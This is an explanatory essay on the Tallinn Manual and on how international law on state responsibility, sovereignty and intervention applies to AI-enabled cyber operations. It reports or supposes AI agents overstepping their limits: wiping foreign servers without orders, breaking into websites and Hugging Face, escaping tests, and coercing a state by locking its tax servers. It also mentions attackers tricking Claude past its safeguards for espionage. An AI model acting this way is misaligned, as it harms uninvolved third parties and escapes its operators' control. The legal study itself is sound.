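# The Tallinn Manual and AI-enabled cyber operations

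## What the Tallinn Manual is and how much weight it carries

The Tallinn Manual is a book in which independent lawyers set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. It first appeared in 2013, and a much larger second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, replaced it in 2017. It is not a treaty. It is written for government legal advisers, who must tell ministers and commanders whether another state has broken the law and what their own state may do in response. These advisers now face harder cases, in which AI software rather than a person chose the target, found the way in, or kept going after its operator would have stopped. The Manual is the most comprehensive guide to the general law that governs such cases, so advisers need to know how much legal weight its statements carry.

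### Two editions, two groups of authors

In the spring of 2007, cyberattacks disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen, 2018), by one of the experts who wrote the manual's first edition, lists these attacks among the reasons for the project. In 2008 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution, opened in Tallinn. In 2009 it invited a group of lawyers under Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017) places the project in a line of unofficial manuals that runs from the Oxford Manual of 1880 to manuals on war at sea (1994) and air and missile warfare (2009).

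The group held eight three-day meetings in Tallinn between 2010 and 2012 and approved its final text in July 2012. The 2013 edition has 95 rules, most of which concern when a state may use force and how it must fight once an armed conflict is under way. That focus left out most hostile cyber activity, since nearly all of it is theft, disruption or meddling that falls well short of war. For that reason, Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, wrote in Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* (2015) that the first edition was of "modest practical importance", though he also thought it magisterial.

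According to its publisher, the 2017 edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, contains 154 rules, and the new ones deal with peacetime: sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights, diplomatic law, and the law of the sea, air and space. The manual leaves out some subjects, including international criminal law, trade law, intellectual property and domestic law.

The book has two sets of authors. The Tallinn centre convened a new International Group of Experts for the peacetime law, with Schmitt again as project director. Those experts wrote the new rules and replaced the first nine rules of the 2013 text. The rest of the 2013 material went into the new edition with changes the 2013 group approved, plus one new rule on individual criminal responsibility. The 2013 group never vetted the peacetime rules, and the 2017 group is not responsible for the rules on force and war. An adviser who cites "the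 Tallinn experts" on both self-defence and sovereignty is therefore citing two different groups.

### How to read an entry

Each entry opens with a black-letter rule, a short numbered statement of law that every expert in the group agreed on. The commentary that follows gives the rule's legal basis, explains its terms, works through practical cases and records where the experts disagreed.

Unanimity has a price. In February 2017 Schmitt published a guide for readers, Just Security's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law of Cyber Operations*, and took Rule 2 as his example. It provides that a state has sovereign authority over the cyber infrastructure, people and cyber activities on its territory, subject to its obligations under international law. "This is hardly a normative epiphany," he wrote. Nineteen lawyers can all sign a sentence like that because it decides so little. The questions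 that bring an adviser to the book usually sit one level down, in the commentary, where the wording follows a code:

- A "split" means that the experts divided roughly in half.
- "Majority" and "minority" mark a clear division.
- "A few" stands for one or two people.
- Where the experts "acknowledge" a position, they thought it reasonable but none of them held it. It usually came from a state.
- In some places the commentary simply records that the law is unsettled.

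Outside its rules and undisputed commentary, the Tallinn Manual records the positions of particular experts. For example, Estonia keeps backup copies of critical government data on servers in other countries, which it calls digital embassies. If another state tampered with that data and left Estonia unable to perform a government function, most of the experts thought this would violate Estonia's sovereignty even though nothing happened on Estonian soil, because they considered the governmental nature of the function decisive. A few disagreed, reasoning that sovereignty is exclusive and that the majority's view would involve the sovereignty of two states in the same act. The commentary to Rule 4 includes both views, so an adviser who writes that "the Manual holds" the majority view misreports it. Schmitt himself warns readers to be sceptical of claims that the Manual takes a particular position.

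### Who stands behind it

The experts acted in their personal capacity when they drafted the Tallinn Manual, including those who held government jobs at the time. Newspapers wrongly called the first edition NATO doctrine, and some people still do. The Tallinn centre, which hosted and paid for the meetings, is accredited by NATO but is not part of it. Accreditation means that the centre supports NATO's mission with training and research. Observers joined the discussions, but the experts did not need their consent to adopt the rules. During the first edition, the observers included NATO's transformation command, the International Committee of the Red Cross and US Cyber Command.

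The Manual itself binds no state, but a rule in it binds states if it correctly describes customary international law. The experts agreed that their rules reflect custom, except where a rule expressly refers to a treaty. Custom arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. It binds every state, except perhaps one that objected persistently while the custom was forming. A rule that misstates custom is only the opinion of nineteen or so lawyers. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of leading scholars, which include the Manual, are a subsidiary means of determining what the law is.

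The Manual's weight therefore depends on whether the experts described the law correctly, and they had little evidence to work from. Schmitt's introduction acknowledges that few treaties deal directly with cyber operations, that states keep most of their cyber practice secret, and that they had said little in public about what they thought the law required. Because the experts had access to hardly any record of cyber practice from which to infer custom, they took general rules that predate computer networks and asked how each would apply. They insisted that the result was entirely *lex lata*, the law as it exists, and included no *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be. Some critics doubt that anyone can keep the two apart when applying old rules to new facts.

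### Whether states follow it

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, Efrony and Shany (2018) studied how states reacted in eleven cases of cyber operations, all later than the publication of the Manual's first edition in 2013. They examined whether the governments involved referred to their legal rights and obligations in the way the Manual describes them, and whether their conduct fit its rules.

Efrony and Shany found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Manual's rules, and found that states differed in how much legal certainty they wanted in cyberspace. In their reading, governments treated invoking international law as optional and often handled incidents on a political track parallel to the legal one. But they also found that states increasingly need to coordinate their responses to cyberattacks, which may make them more willing to accept a shared set of rules.

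The study covers only eleven incidents, and silence is hard to interpret. A government that doesn't comment on the law after an intrusion may doubt the rule, lack evidence it can show in public, or want to keep the same option open for its own hackers. The study does show that unanimity among the Tallinn experts was a poor guide to what governments would say publicly. This conflicts with Schmitt's advice to states that a position on which all the experts agreed was likely to be "an easy sell".

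Boer, in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (2019), objects to Efrony and Shany's question rather than to their cases. An adviser drafting a memorandum for a minister has no use for the law of the future, she argues, so a manual for advisers has to be presented as a statement of the law in force. Such a statement is always tied to a date, which was the summer of 2012 for the first group and June 2016 for the 2017 edition. If a state behaves differently, the drafters can reply that the law has changed since and that they were right at the time. They can also point to the leeway in the commentary. State practice can hardly refute them unless states deny that international law applies to cyberspace at all. Boer also finds an oddity in the research design. If the rules only restate custom that already existed, Efrony and Shany had no reason to leave out operations from before 2013, and by doing so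 they treated the manual as though it had made new law.

The experts can use the defence Boer describes, but each time they do, they concede that part of the book is out of date. Schmitt expected this. In a 2013 talk that Boer quotes, he said that states would be unwilling to accept some of the rules, and gave the threshold for an armed attack as an example. Boer does not ask whether the experts got the law right, and her argument gives no reason to think they got it wrong. For an adviser in late 2026, a Tallinn rule is good evidence of how a group of specialists saw the law in June 2016, and the next step is to find out what states have said since.

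### What states have said

Governments had some influence on the 2017 text. They had kept their distance from the first edition, but the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on drafts of the second, in what became the Hague Process. Legal advisers from over 35 states attended a meeting in April 2015. Lawfare reported that most came from outside both NATO and the West, with Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Brazil among the states represented. Over three two-day sessions, the process drew delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Some sent written comments. After a US State Department representative spotted what Schmitt calls a basic error, the experts rewrote an important part of a chapter.

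The consultations with states answer the charge that the Manual was a purely academic exercise, but they do not show that states agree with it. Participants met on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to a government. The comments were unofficial, and the experts were free to ignore them. Where the experts did take up a state's view, the commentary does not name the state, so a reader cannot tell from the book whether China, for example, objected to a particular rule. Schmitt adds that attendance does not imply endorsement. He directed the project, and most of the public account of these consultations comes from him.

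National positions, which are states' published statements of how they think international law applies in cyberspace, are better evidence. They publicly supply the kind of *opinio juris* that the experts lacked in 2016, and most are more recent than Efrony and Shany's study. *Further building common understandings on international law and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counted 31 other states that had published positions when Thailand issued its own, along with the African Union and the European Union. By October 2026 the number of states had reached 37, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

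Thirty-seven states are fewer than one in five of the UN's 193 members. The two regional statements cover more states, since the African Union alone has 55 members, but a text that so many governments have to agree on tends to stay general. More national positions will probably follow. In 2024 officials from 46 states attended workshops in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington on how to write one. A practical guide followed in 2025, the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which the CCDCOE produced with the Estonian and Japanese foreign ministries and the University of Exeter.

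States' published positions broadly support the Manual's basic premise that existing international law applies to cyber operations, but they differ on how particular rules apply. Some of the differences concern the rules an adviser needs most, such as whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break and what counts as an attack in war. On these points, a state's published position outweighs the commentary, at least as evidence of what that state will accept. It makes sense to take the rule from the Manual, check the commentary for disagreement, and then read any positions published by the states in the dispute.

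### The third edition

In remarks published by the University of Reading, Schmitt said the Manual needed a new edition to stay accurate because states were now taking positions on how the law governs cyber activities. The CCDCOE launched the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project in 2021 and planned for it to take five years. Schmitt directs the project and is a general editor alongside Liis Vihul, who managed the 2017 edition, and Marko Milanovic, a professor at Reading.

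The method is more open than before, with an online tool that lets experts anywhere propose changes to the 2017 rules and commentary. The editors are to work from state practice, official statements by states, the activities of international organisations and the forums they sponsor, and the writings of eminent scholars. Like the 2017 edition, the new one will be a scholarly restatement that is not binding and does not represent any government's position. Parts of the text exist in some form, since the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced in June 2025 that two of its scholars, Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan, had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of cyber disputes.

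The five years from 2021 run to 2026, but no text of the new edition had appeared by late that year. Just Security's author page for Marko Milanovic describes the project as ongoing. The 2017 edition is therefore still the current one, and its statement of the law is more than ten years old.

### Autonomous software and the Lieber Manual

The Manual's 2017 edition states the law as of June 2016, and the field has changed a lot in the ten years since. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed to find, patch and exploit software flaws with no human help. The experts acknowledged in the Manual's definitions that software can act by itself, both as software agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and as worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. But they did not work out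 the legal consequences when the program, and not its operator, makes the choice that causes the harm.

AI-enabled operations are still subject to law. The experts started from the position that rules older than cyberspace apply to cyber operations without being re-enacted, and the same reasoning extends to AI. On autonomy, however, an adviser lacks the worked cases and the record of how much support each reading had among the experts, which make the Manual useful elsewhere. The adviser has to build the argument from general rules and cannot claim that the Tallinn experts endorsed it.

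A second manual may supply some of this. The Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, at the US Military Academy at West Point, is preparing the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, and much of the work is done through specialist workshops. The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy ran one in October 2025 to support the section on AI-enabled cyber operations. Another, in April 2026, addressed state responsibility for operations that use AI.

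At a workshop in Singapore that same month, Watts said the project was inspired by the Tallinn manuals, and the report of the meeting, NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop*, describes a method that closely follows theirs. The drafters rely on the orthodox sources of international law, aim to record the range of reasonable views rather than promote one, and disclaim any intention of making new law. The report also describes a "red team" review, in which reviewers attack the draft to expose its weak points, and consultations with outside experts and states that were still to come. The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and now extends to other military AI, including tools that only advise a human commander. Participants in Singapore did not agree on whether existing law is enough for systems of such speed and autonomy, or whether it has gaps that need to be filled.

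The Lieber Institute expects work on the Lieber Manual to run into 2027. Even when finished, it may help less with everyday intrusions than with wartime ones, since its title limits it to warfare and most cyber operations take place in peacetime. Schmitt, who co-leads it, also directed the first two Tallinn editions and directs the third, and Watts was a member of the 2013 Tallinn group. An adviser should therefore be slow to count agreement between the two manuals as two independent opinions.

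## Deciding whether a state is responsible for what an AI agent did

In a hypothetical case, someone is stealing data from State A and sending the files out through State B. A's military cyber command deploys an AI agent, software that plans and takes its own steps towards a goal, with orders to stop the theft. Without orders to do so, the agent enters 200 servers in B and wipes them. Neither B's government nor the owners of the servers had any part in the theft. B's legal adviser must work out whose act this was. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem asks what would follow if a state's defensive AI did something like this without the knowledge of the people who deployed it.

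Under Rule 14 of the Tallinn Manual, a state is responsible for a cyber act if the act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owed. Attribution, governed by Rules 15 to 17, does not depend on whether anyone in the state meant harm, though the rule the state broke may require such intent.

The Manual's rules on state responsibility have stronger legal support than much of the Manual because they follow the articles on the subject that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. International courts often cite those articles. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN counted 163 cases that referred to them between 2001 and January 2016.

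### Finding the machine and finding the state

Technical attribution identifies the machines, methods and people behind an operation. Legal attribution is the finding that the operation counts as an act of a state. Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, also distinguish political attribution, in which a government publicly blames another for strategic reasons or based on intelligence. Such an accusation may win allies, but it does not establish a legal right to take countermeasures.

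B's technical evidence may prove less than it seems to. The use of a tank or warship once made it almost certain that the state that owned it was responsible. But hackers can take over government servers or make an operation look as if it came from them. Jensen reports that the Tallinn experts therefore thought tracing an operation to government infrastructure is usually not enough to attribute it to that state. If B's engineers trace the wiping to A's military network, they have a good lead, but B still needs evidence that A's people were running the agent.

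International law sets no single standard of proof. The Tallinn experts thought that the graver the breach a state alleges, the more confident it should be in its evidence. Governments have offered phrases such as "a sufficient level of confidence" (Germany), which give little help in judging particular evidence. In the 2025 report, the European contributors held that no standard applies outside a courtroom and that a state that blames the wrong country simply bears the legal consequences. Their Chinese colleagues wanted a minimum threshold even for a state acting on its own. If B uses AI tools to sift its logs, it must still be able to justify each step from the data to the conclusion. Chen and colleagues warn that the output of such tools can be hard to explain or verify.

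### Organs, borrowed units and contractors

Under Rule 15, whatever a state's organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include the armed forces, intelligence agencies and any other public body, whatever its rank. A group without official status also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and works as its instrument. Rule 15 also covers private bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a security firm has legal authority to attack a foreign network, for example, the attack is an act of the state, but the firm's ordinary business is not.

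Under Rule 16, if State C placed one of its cyber units at State A's disposal, and the unit worked exclusively under A's control and on A's behalf, the unit's operations would be acts of A. The rule does not cover lent software, because a program is not an organ of a state. If C only supplied the AI agent, C would be responsible at most for assisting A, and only if C knew of the unlawful operation and meant to help.

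### Proxies and effective control

Most cyber operations come from people outside the formal structure of any state. Under Rule 17, a state is responsible for these operations only if they were "engaged in pursuant to its instructions or under its direction or control", or if the state later adopts them as its own.

Instructions are the simplest link, as when an army asks a company to carry out a particular cyber operation in support of a battle. Lawyers disagree about how specific the instructions must be. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's work on the articles, thought an open-ended order also covers acts incidental to the task. Direction suggests continuing guidance, though courts tend to treat it together with control.

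The Tallinn experts adopted the "effective control" test from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which requires the state to control the specific operation in which the violation took place. According to the Manual's commentary, this includes the power to start parts of the operation and to order them to stop. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it because the rebels could have committed them without American control. Jensen writes that a state could likewise supply the malware, name the targets and pick the date for a cyber operation and still not be responsible. Some people allege that Russia did these things in the 2007 attacks on Estonia.

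Effective control is hard to prove because the state and the hackers both have reason to hide the decisive evidence. Investigators can sometimes find payments, shared tools or a safe haven, but none of these is enough. They need to show who was running a particular operation while it was under way, and governments can arrange their dealings with hackers to leave no record of this.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, meaning that the state supports the group and helps plan its activities in general. Some lawyers want to use this test for cyber operations. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to call it the law, and they point out that many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to meet it anyway.

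Adoption after the fact is rarer still. The state has to embrace the operation explicitly and at the highest level, so approving remarks by officials are not enough. The Tallinn experts thought a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to shield the hackers so they could continue.

### When software chose the act

None of these rules deals with a program that selects its own targets. Samuli Haataja, a law lecturer at Griffith University in Australia, addresses this problem in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, published by the CCDCOE. He treats autonomous software as a tool that people build, give a goal and switch on, so the legal question is what those people did and for whom. They exercise their control in advance, so it makes no difference that nobody was supervising the software when it acted.

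Haataja would attribute the acts of two programs, Stuxnet and Mayhem, to whoever deployed them, because people had set the overall goal even where they could not foresee the steps. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, ran without live instructions, but its developers knew in advance what it would do. Mayhem, which won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, often surprised its developers with its choices about which software flaws to patch.

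His chapter also describes difficulties with this view. The legal scholar Rafał Michalczak argues that unpredictable software leaves a gap in the causal link between its user's actions and the outcome. In 2007 the UN's commission on trade law explained that the law attributes a system's acts to people because the system can perform only within its pre-programmed structure. The commission added that this reasoning might no longer hold once systems began to modify their own instructions. A European Parliament report of 2016 even suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

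Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that AI systems can increasingly "function as actors themselves", since they can find weaknesses and carry out attacks in repeated cycles. This describes the security problem well, but it doesn't follow that the law should treat the agent as a responsible party. The agent cannot be sued or made to pay, and if it were held responsible instead of the state, a state could escape responsibility by automating its operations. Haataja adds that a state could not avoid responsibility by giving software legal personality in domestic law, because international attribution depends on an entity's real connection to the state, not its domestic status.

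An AI agent can act outside its operator's instructions even while its code runs exactly as built. Haataja reasons that software cannot act contrary to its programming and so cannot act outside its instructions, which was true enough of Stuxnet. But developers train today's language models instead of writing out each step, and operators instruct the resulting agents in ordinary words, which the agents may not follow. EJIL: Talk! reports that OpenAI used the phrase "misaligned model activity" for an agent that hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

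The tool view still applies to state organs, because it rests on the decision to deploy the agent. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop on AI in military cyber operations where some participants likewise thought that AI changes the degree of the problem but not its kind. Others wanted lawyers to revisit their conclusions as the technology develops.

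### Acts beyond instructions

A state is responsible for what its organs do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The classic case is a 1929 award concerning Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from him, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible, whatever the soldiers' orders, because they had used their uniforms and an army building. A state is likewise responsible if a member of its cyber unit attacks a foreign network in defiance of orders. It is not responsible if an official uses government access for a private fraud, because the official is then acting in a personal capacity.

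The rule on disobedient organs is not strictly needed for a machine. If the agent is a tool, only the people using it can exceed their authority, and the question is whether they deployed it in an official capacity. The rule would matter if, for example, an officer in A's cyber command launched the agent after a superior had forbidden it. It also gives B's adviser a fallback if a tribunal refuses to see the agent as a mere tool. The agent would still depend completely on A, which would make it an organ in fact, and the rule would then cover the wiping.

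The wiping of the 200 servers is therefore A's act under either analysis, because A's cyber command is a state organ and its staff deployed the agent on an official mission. It does not matter that no one ordered the wiping. A's better defence would be to dispute the facts by arguing that it never ran the agent or that someone else had taken control of it.

The answer is less certain if a private firm ran the agent for A. If domestic law had empowered the firm to defend government networks, Rule 15 would apply, along with the rule on exceeding authority. The Manual's commentary gives a close parallel in which a company authorised only to carry out passive defence hacks back at the attackers. The state is responsible for that because hacking back was incidental to the defence it had entrusted to the company.

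If the firm acted only on A's instructions, Rule 17 would make A responsible for acts incidental to the mission but not for those clearly beyond it. Wiping servers to stop a theft routed through B looks incidental. Some AI behaviour would be harder to classify. In spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. If a contractor's agents did that during a state mission, A could plausibly argue that the bulletin board had nothing to do with its instructions. Haataja would attribute the act to A as long as the firm had programmed the agents for the mission, but that conclusion seems hasty when agents stray this far.

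### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the account the Lieber Institute quotes, Claude itself carried out much of the intrusion and data theft, with little human supervision.

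Claude's share of the work matters less for attribution than it might seem. People selected the targets and tricked the model into bypassing its safeguards, so this is an easy case for the tool view, and the operation was the group's. Linking the group to China is harder, and would be just as hard if people had typed every command. "State-sponsored" is not a legal category. If the group was part of a Chinese ministry, Rule 15 would apply. If it was private, Rule 17 would require instructions, direction or effective control over this campaign, and money or encouragement would not be enough. A company's report can supply technical evidence of the link, but it is not a legal finding.

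AI may make a state's responsibility even harder to prove. If one operator with a commercial model can do what once took a team, investigators have fewer people and messages to trace back to a government.

### When a company's own agent breaks in

The incidents of 2026 were different because no government appeared to be behind them. EJIL: Talk! lists the hijacked German website, a July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four incidents that Anthropic had reported by September. News of the Australian government website incident followed later that month. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so an operation was a state's act only if a government had instructed or controlled it, given the company governmental authority to carry it out, or adopted it afterwards.

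Australia might still have a claim against the state from whose territory the agent operated. The duty of due diligence goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and "produce serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end such an operation. Because the duty attaches to territory, Australia's adviser would need to know where the agent's servers were, which may not be where the company has its offices.

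The territorial state must also have actual or constructive knowledge of the operation. Constructive knowledge means that the state should have known about it in the normal course of events. In the Corfu Channel case, the court presumed that Albania knew about the mines. But the Tallinn experts did not require states to monitor their networks or take preventive measures. If a government learns of a break-in from the company's press statement, after the agent has stopped, there is no ongoing operation for it to end. Jensen sees the same weakness in ordinary cases, where the territorial state often learns of an operation only after the victim has suffered enough harm to investigate it.

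After several disclosures in one year, a government knows that AI agents sometimes escape from tests, so it is harder for it to plead ignorance. Under the Manual's approach, though, this general knowledge probably does not count as knowing about the next break-in. Italy takes a broader view of the due diligence duty, which it says includes taking measures to prevent potentially significant harm. On that view, a state that hosts AI companies might have to regulate how they test their agents.

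The harm must also be serious. The 2013 edition's single rule on due diligence, which Schmitt quotes, covered acts that "adversely and unlawfully affect other States". The 2017 wording sets a higher threshold, but the experts could not say exactly where it lies. They agreed only that physical damage or injury is not required. Unauthorised entry into one government website would probably not meet the threshold by itself, but a week-long shutdown of a benefits system by an agent might.

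States also disagree about whether the duty binds them at all. According to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of national positions, France calls it a customary obligation. The African Union and the Czech Republic also treat it as binding, and the Czech position extends to operations of which a state should reasonably be aware. Israel and New Zealand expressed doubts in 2020. The United Kingdom did so in 2021, arguing that states had described due diligence in cyberspace as a non-binding norm, so there was not yet enough practice to make it custom. The UN expert reports of 2013 and 2015 use "should" where the Manual has "must". A claim by Australia would therefore depend partly on which state it was against.

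Due diligence also affects the dispute over the 200 servers, because A might answer B's complaint by saying that B had let thieves use its territory. That reply works only if the duty binds B, the theft affected A's rights and did serious enough harm, and B knew or should have known about the theft and failed to take feasible steps. A could have informed B by reporting the theft and asking for help. If A sent the agent without doing so, and B had no other reason to know, B had breached no duty of diligence, and A has a weaker case for defending the wiping as a countermeasure.

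## Deciding whether sovereignty was violated and what response is lawful

B's adviser can attribute the wiping of the 200 servers to State A, but A is responsible only if it also broke a rule. Suppose the servers were offline for three days while technicians restored them from backups. None needed new hardware, and 20 of them belonged to B's tax office.

Rule 4 is the most likely to apply: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." According to the commentary, an operation can violate sovereignty by infringing the other state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, consider this the most important line between lawful and unlawful cyber operations, because few operations are grave enough to count as intervention or force.

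### Damage on another state's territory

The territorial ground depends on what the operation did inside the other state, and it covers private machines as well as government ones. Violations of sovereignty used to usually involve physical acts on foreign soil, and the Tallinn experts reasoned by analogy that a remote operation causing physical damage or injury there is also a violation. They also agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if the victim needs physical repairs to get its systems working again. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives, would be a violation if a state was behind it. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, adds that the prevailing view seems to cover any permanent loss of functionality.

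The experts could not agree about anything less severe, including what happened to B's servers, which worked again once their software was reinstalled. B can look for support in national positions. Costa Rica counts it as a loss of functionality when an operating system or database stops working as intended, for instance because of ransomware, and a wiped server fits that description. Canada is more cautious. In its view, negligible effects don't violate sovereignty, and even some loss of functionality may be permissible. Three days without 200 servers is probably more than negligible, but Canada gives no figure. France goes furthest and treats any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach. Schmitt suspects that other states will hesitate to follow France, because such a broad rule would also prohibit their own operations.

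### Interference with government functions

B has a stronger argument about the tax office. Some functions belong to the state alone, such as collecting taxes, holding elections and enforcing the law. The experts agreed unanimously that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it interferes with such a function, and on this ground the victim need not prove damage.

B does have to show what the 20 servers did. The outage interfered with tax collection if they processed tax returns or payments, but not if they only hosted job advertisements. The Czech position also requires the interference to disrupt the function significantly. A three-day outage might not do that in a quiet month, but it would just before a filing deadline.

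B has another argument, which applies to all 200 servers. Schmitt discusses an autonomous tool that detects crime and breaks into the criminals' systems in another country to disable them. He writes that doing this without that country's consent usurps its law enforcement. A's agent was pursuing thieves through B's servers, so B could say that A was policing B's territory. A would reply that its cyber command was defending its own network, and defence is hard to distinguish from policing.

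Under the Manual, A therefore broke Rule 4 if the 20 servers were doing real tax work at a time when the outage mattered, even if B's argument about the other 180 fails.

### Whether sovereignty is a rule at all

B's case under Rule 4 would fail if the British view is right. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but denied that it creates a separate rule against cyber operations. In his view, international law does not prohibit cyber operations that fall short of intervention. The UK repeated this position in 2021 and 2022, according to Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). The United States has avoided taking a position, saying only that cyber operations may violate international law in certain circumstances. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, attributes both countries' approaches to self-interest,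 since a rule of sovereignty would expose intrusions by their intelligence agencies to legal challenge.

Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, a serving and a former Pentagon lawyer, defended a similar view in 2017. They feared that a general rule would prevent operations against terrorists who use servers in third countries. Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* considers Rule 4 unobjectionable on its own, because many established rules already protect sovereignty, but it disagrees with the commentary, which argues for a free-standing prohibition.

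Schmitt and Vihul reply with two cases from the International Court of Justice. In Corfu Channel, the court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping for mines in its waters. In a later case, it held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on its territory. The court did not classify either act as intervention or force, so Schmitt and Vihul conclude that sovereignty is a rule a state can break without doing either. Their argument is persuasive on whether the rule exists but weaker on how far it reaches, because both cases involved people and equipment on foreign territory, while B's adviser is dealing with remotely deleted files.

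Most states that have taken a clear position accept the rule, including France, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Canada. NATO also accepts it in its 2020 doctrine on cyber operations, though Britain entered a reservation. The African Union goes further and regards any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state as unlawful. Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards this test. He relies mainly on what states say, but China and Russia both invoke sovereignty while other governments accuse them of constant intrusions. He replies that a rule stays intact when a state breaks it but denies doing so.

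Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that "sovereignty" has several meanings and that general statements about it need careful reading. B can safely argue that sovereignty is a rule, but would be unwise to rely on the access test alone.

### Intervention and coercion

Even the UK accepts Rule 66's prohibition on intervening in another state's internal or external affairs. The International Court of Justice identified two elements of prohibited intervention in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The first is that the intervention must concern a matter that international law leaves each state to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*, and the category is broader than inherently governmental functions. For example, higher education isn't an inherently governmental function, because private universities provide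 it in many countries, but regulating it is still a matter for the state.

The second element is coercion, which the Dutch government defines as compelling a state to do, or refrain from doing, something against its will. Influence alone isn't enough. In Schmitt's view, altering the vote count is coercive because it takes away the voters' choice, but spreading disinformation before an election is not, because voters can still choose freely.

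B's tax system plainly falls within the *domaine réservé*, but B also has to show what A was trying to achieve. Schmitt imagines a state that uses ransomware against another country's only international port. This is intervention if the attackers want to force the country to ship its goods through their own state's network, but not if they just want money. A only wanted to stop a theft, not to change B's tax policy or any other policy.

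Coercion is harder to prove than a violation of sovereignty when no human chose the effect. Schmitt concludes that intervention implicitly requires intent, so an accident can't be intervention even if it leaves the victim with no choice. On this reasoning, a state that only wanted to steal vaccine research during a pandemic would not be intervening, even if the theft forced laboratories to shut down to check their data.

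An AI agent could also use coercion without being told to. Suppose A's agent had locked the tax servers and offered to release them once B's police arrested the thieves. Its logs might set out the plan explicitly. But if the law treats the agent as a tool, that plan is not the intent of any person in A, so the requirement of intent gives A a defence even though the coercion is obvious. To overcome that defence, B would need evidence that someone in A had expected such tactics, or had learned of the demand and did not withdraw it.

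If the British view of sovereignty is correct, B may therefore have no claim over the wiped servers under either rule. B's best argument would rely on the UK's own reading of intervention, which Kurosaki describes as expansive.

### Harm that nobody intended

Intent matters much less under Rule 4. Schmitt finds that the duty to respect sovereignty, unlike rules such as the ban on genocide, has no intent requirement. He concludes that a state can violate sovereignty through effects that were unforeseen or even unforeseeable. One of his examples is an autonomous tool sent to map a foreign network. Cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but if the tool unexpectedly damages the network, the state that sent it has violated sovereignty.

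In her EJIL: Talk! article, van Benthem asks whether the obligations that protect sovereignty require intent or another mental element, and looks to national positions for the answer. Canada's position counts both intended and unintended consequences towards a violation.

A could still plead that its officers reasonably but mistakenly believed the agent would stay inside A's network. Human rights law and the law of armed conflict sometimes excuse honest and reasonable mistakes of fact. Schmitt considers a very similar case, in which a lawful response against one state spills over and permanently disables systems in another. He acknowledges that the law is unsettled but would reject the excuse, because the innocent state would otherwise bear the loss with no right to reparation. He also argues that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reason there is for it to carry the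 risk. These are policy arguments, and he has no judgment on sovereignty to cite for them. He predicts that states will take the same view as AI tools become common.

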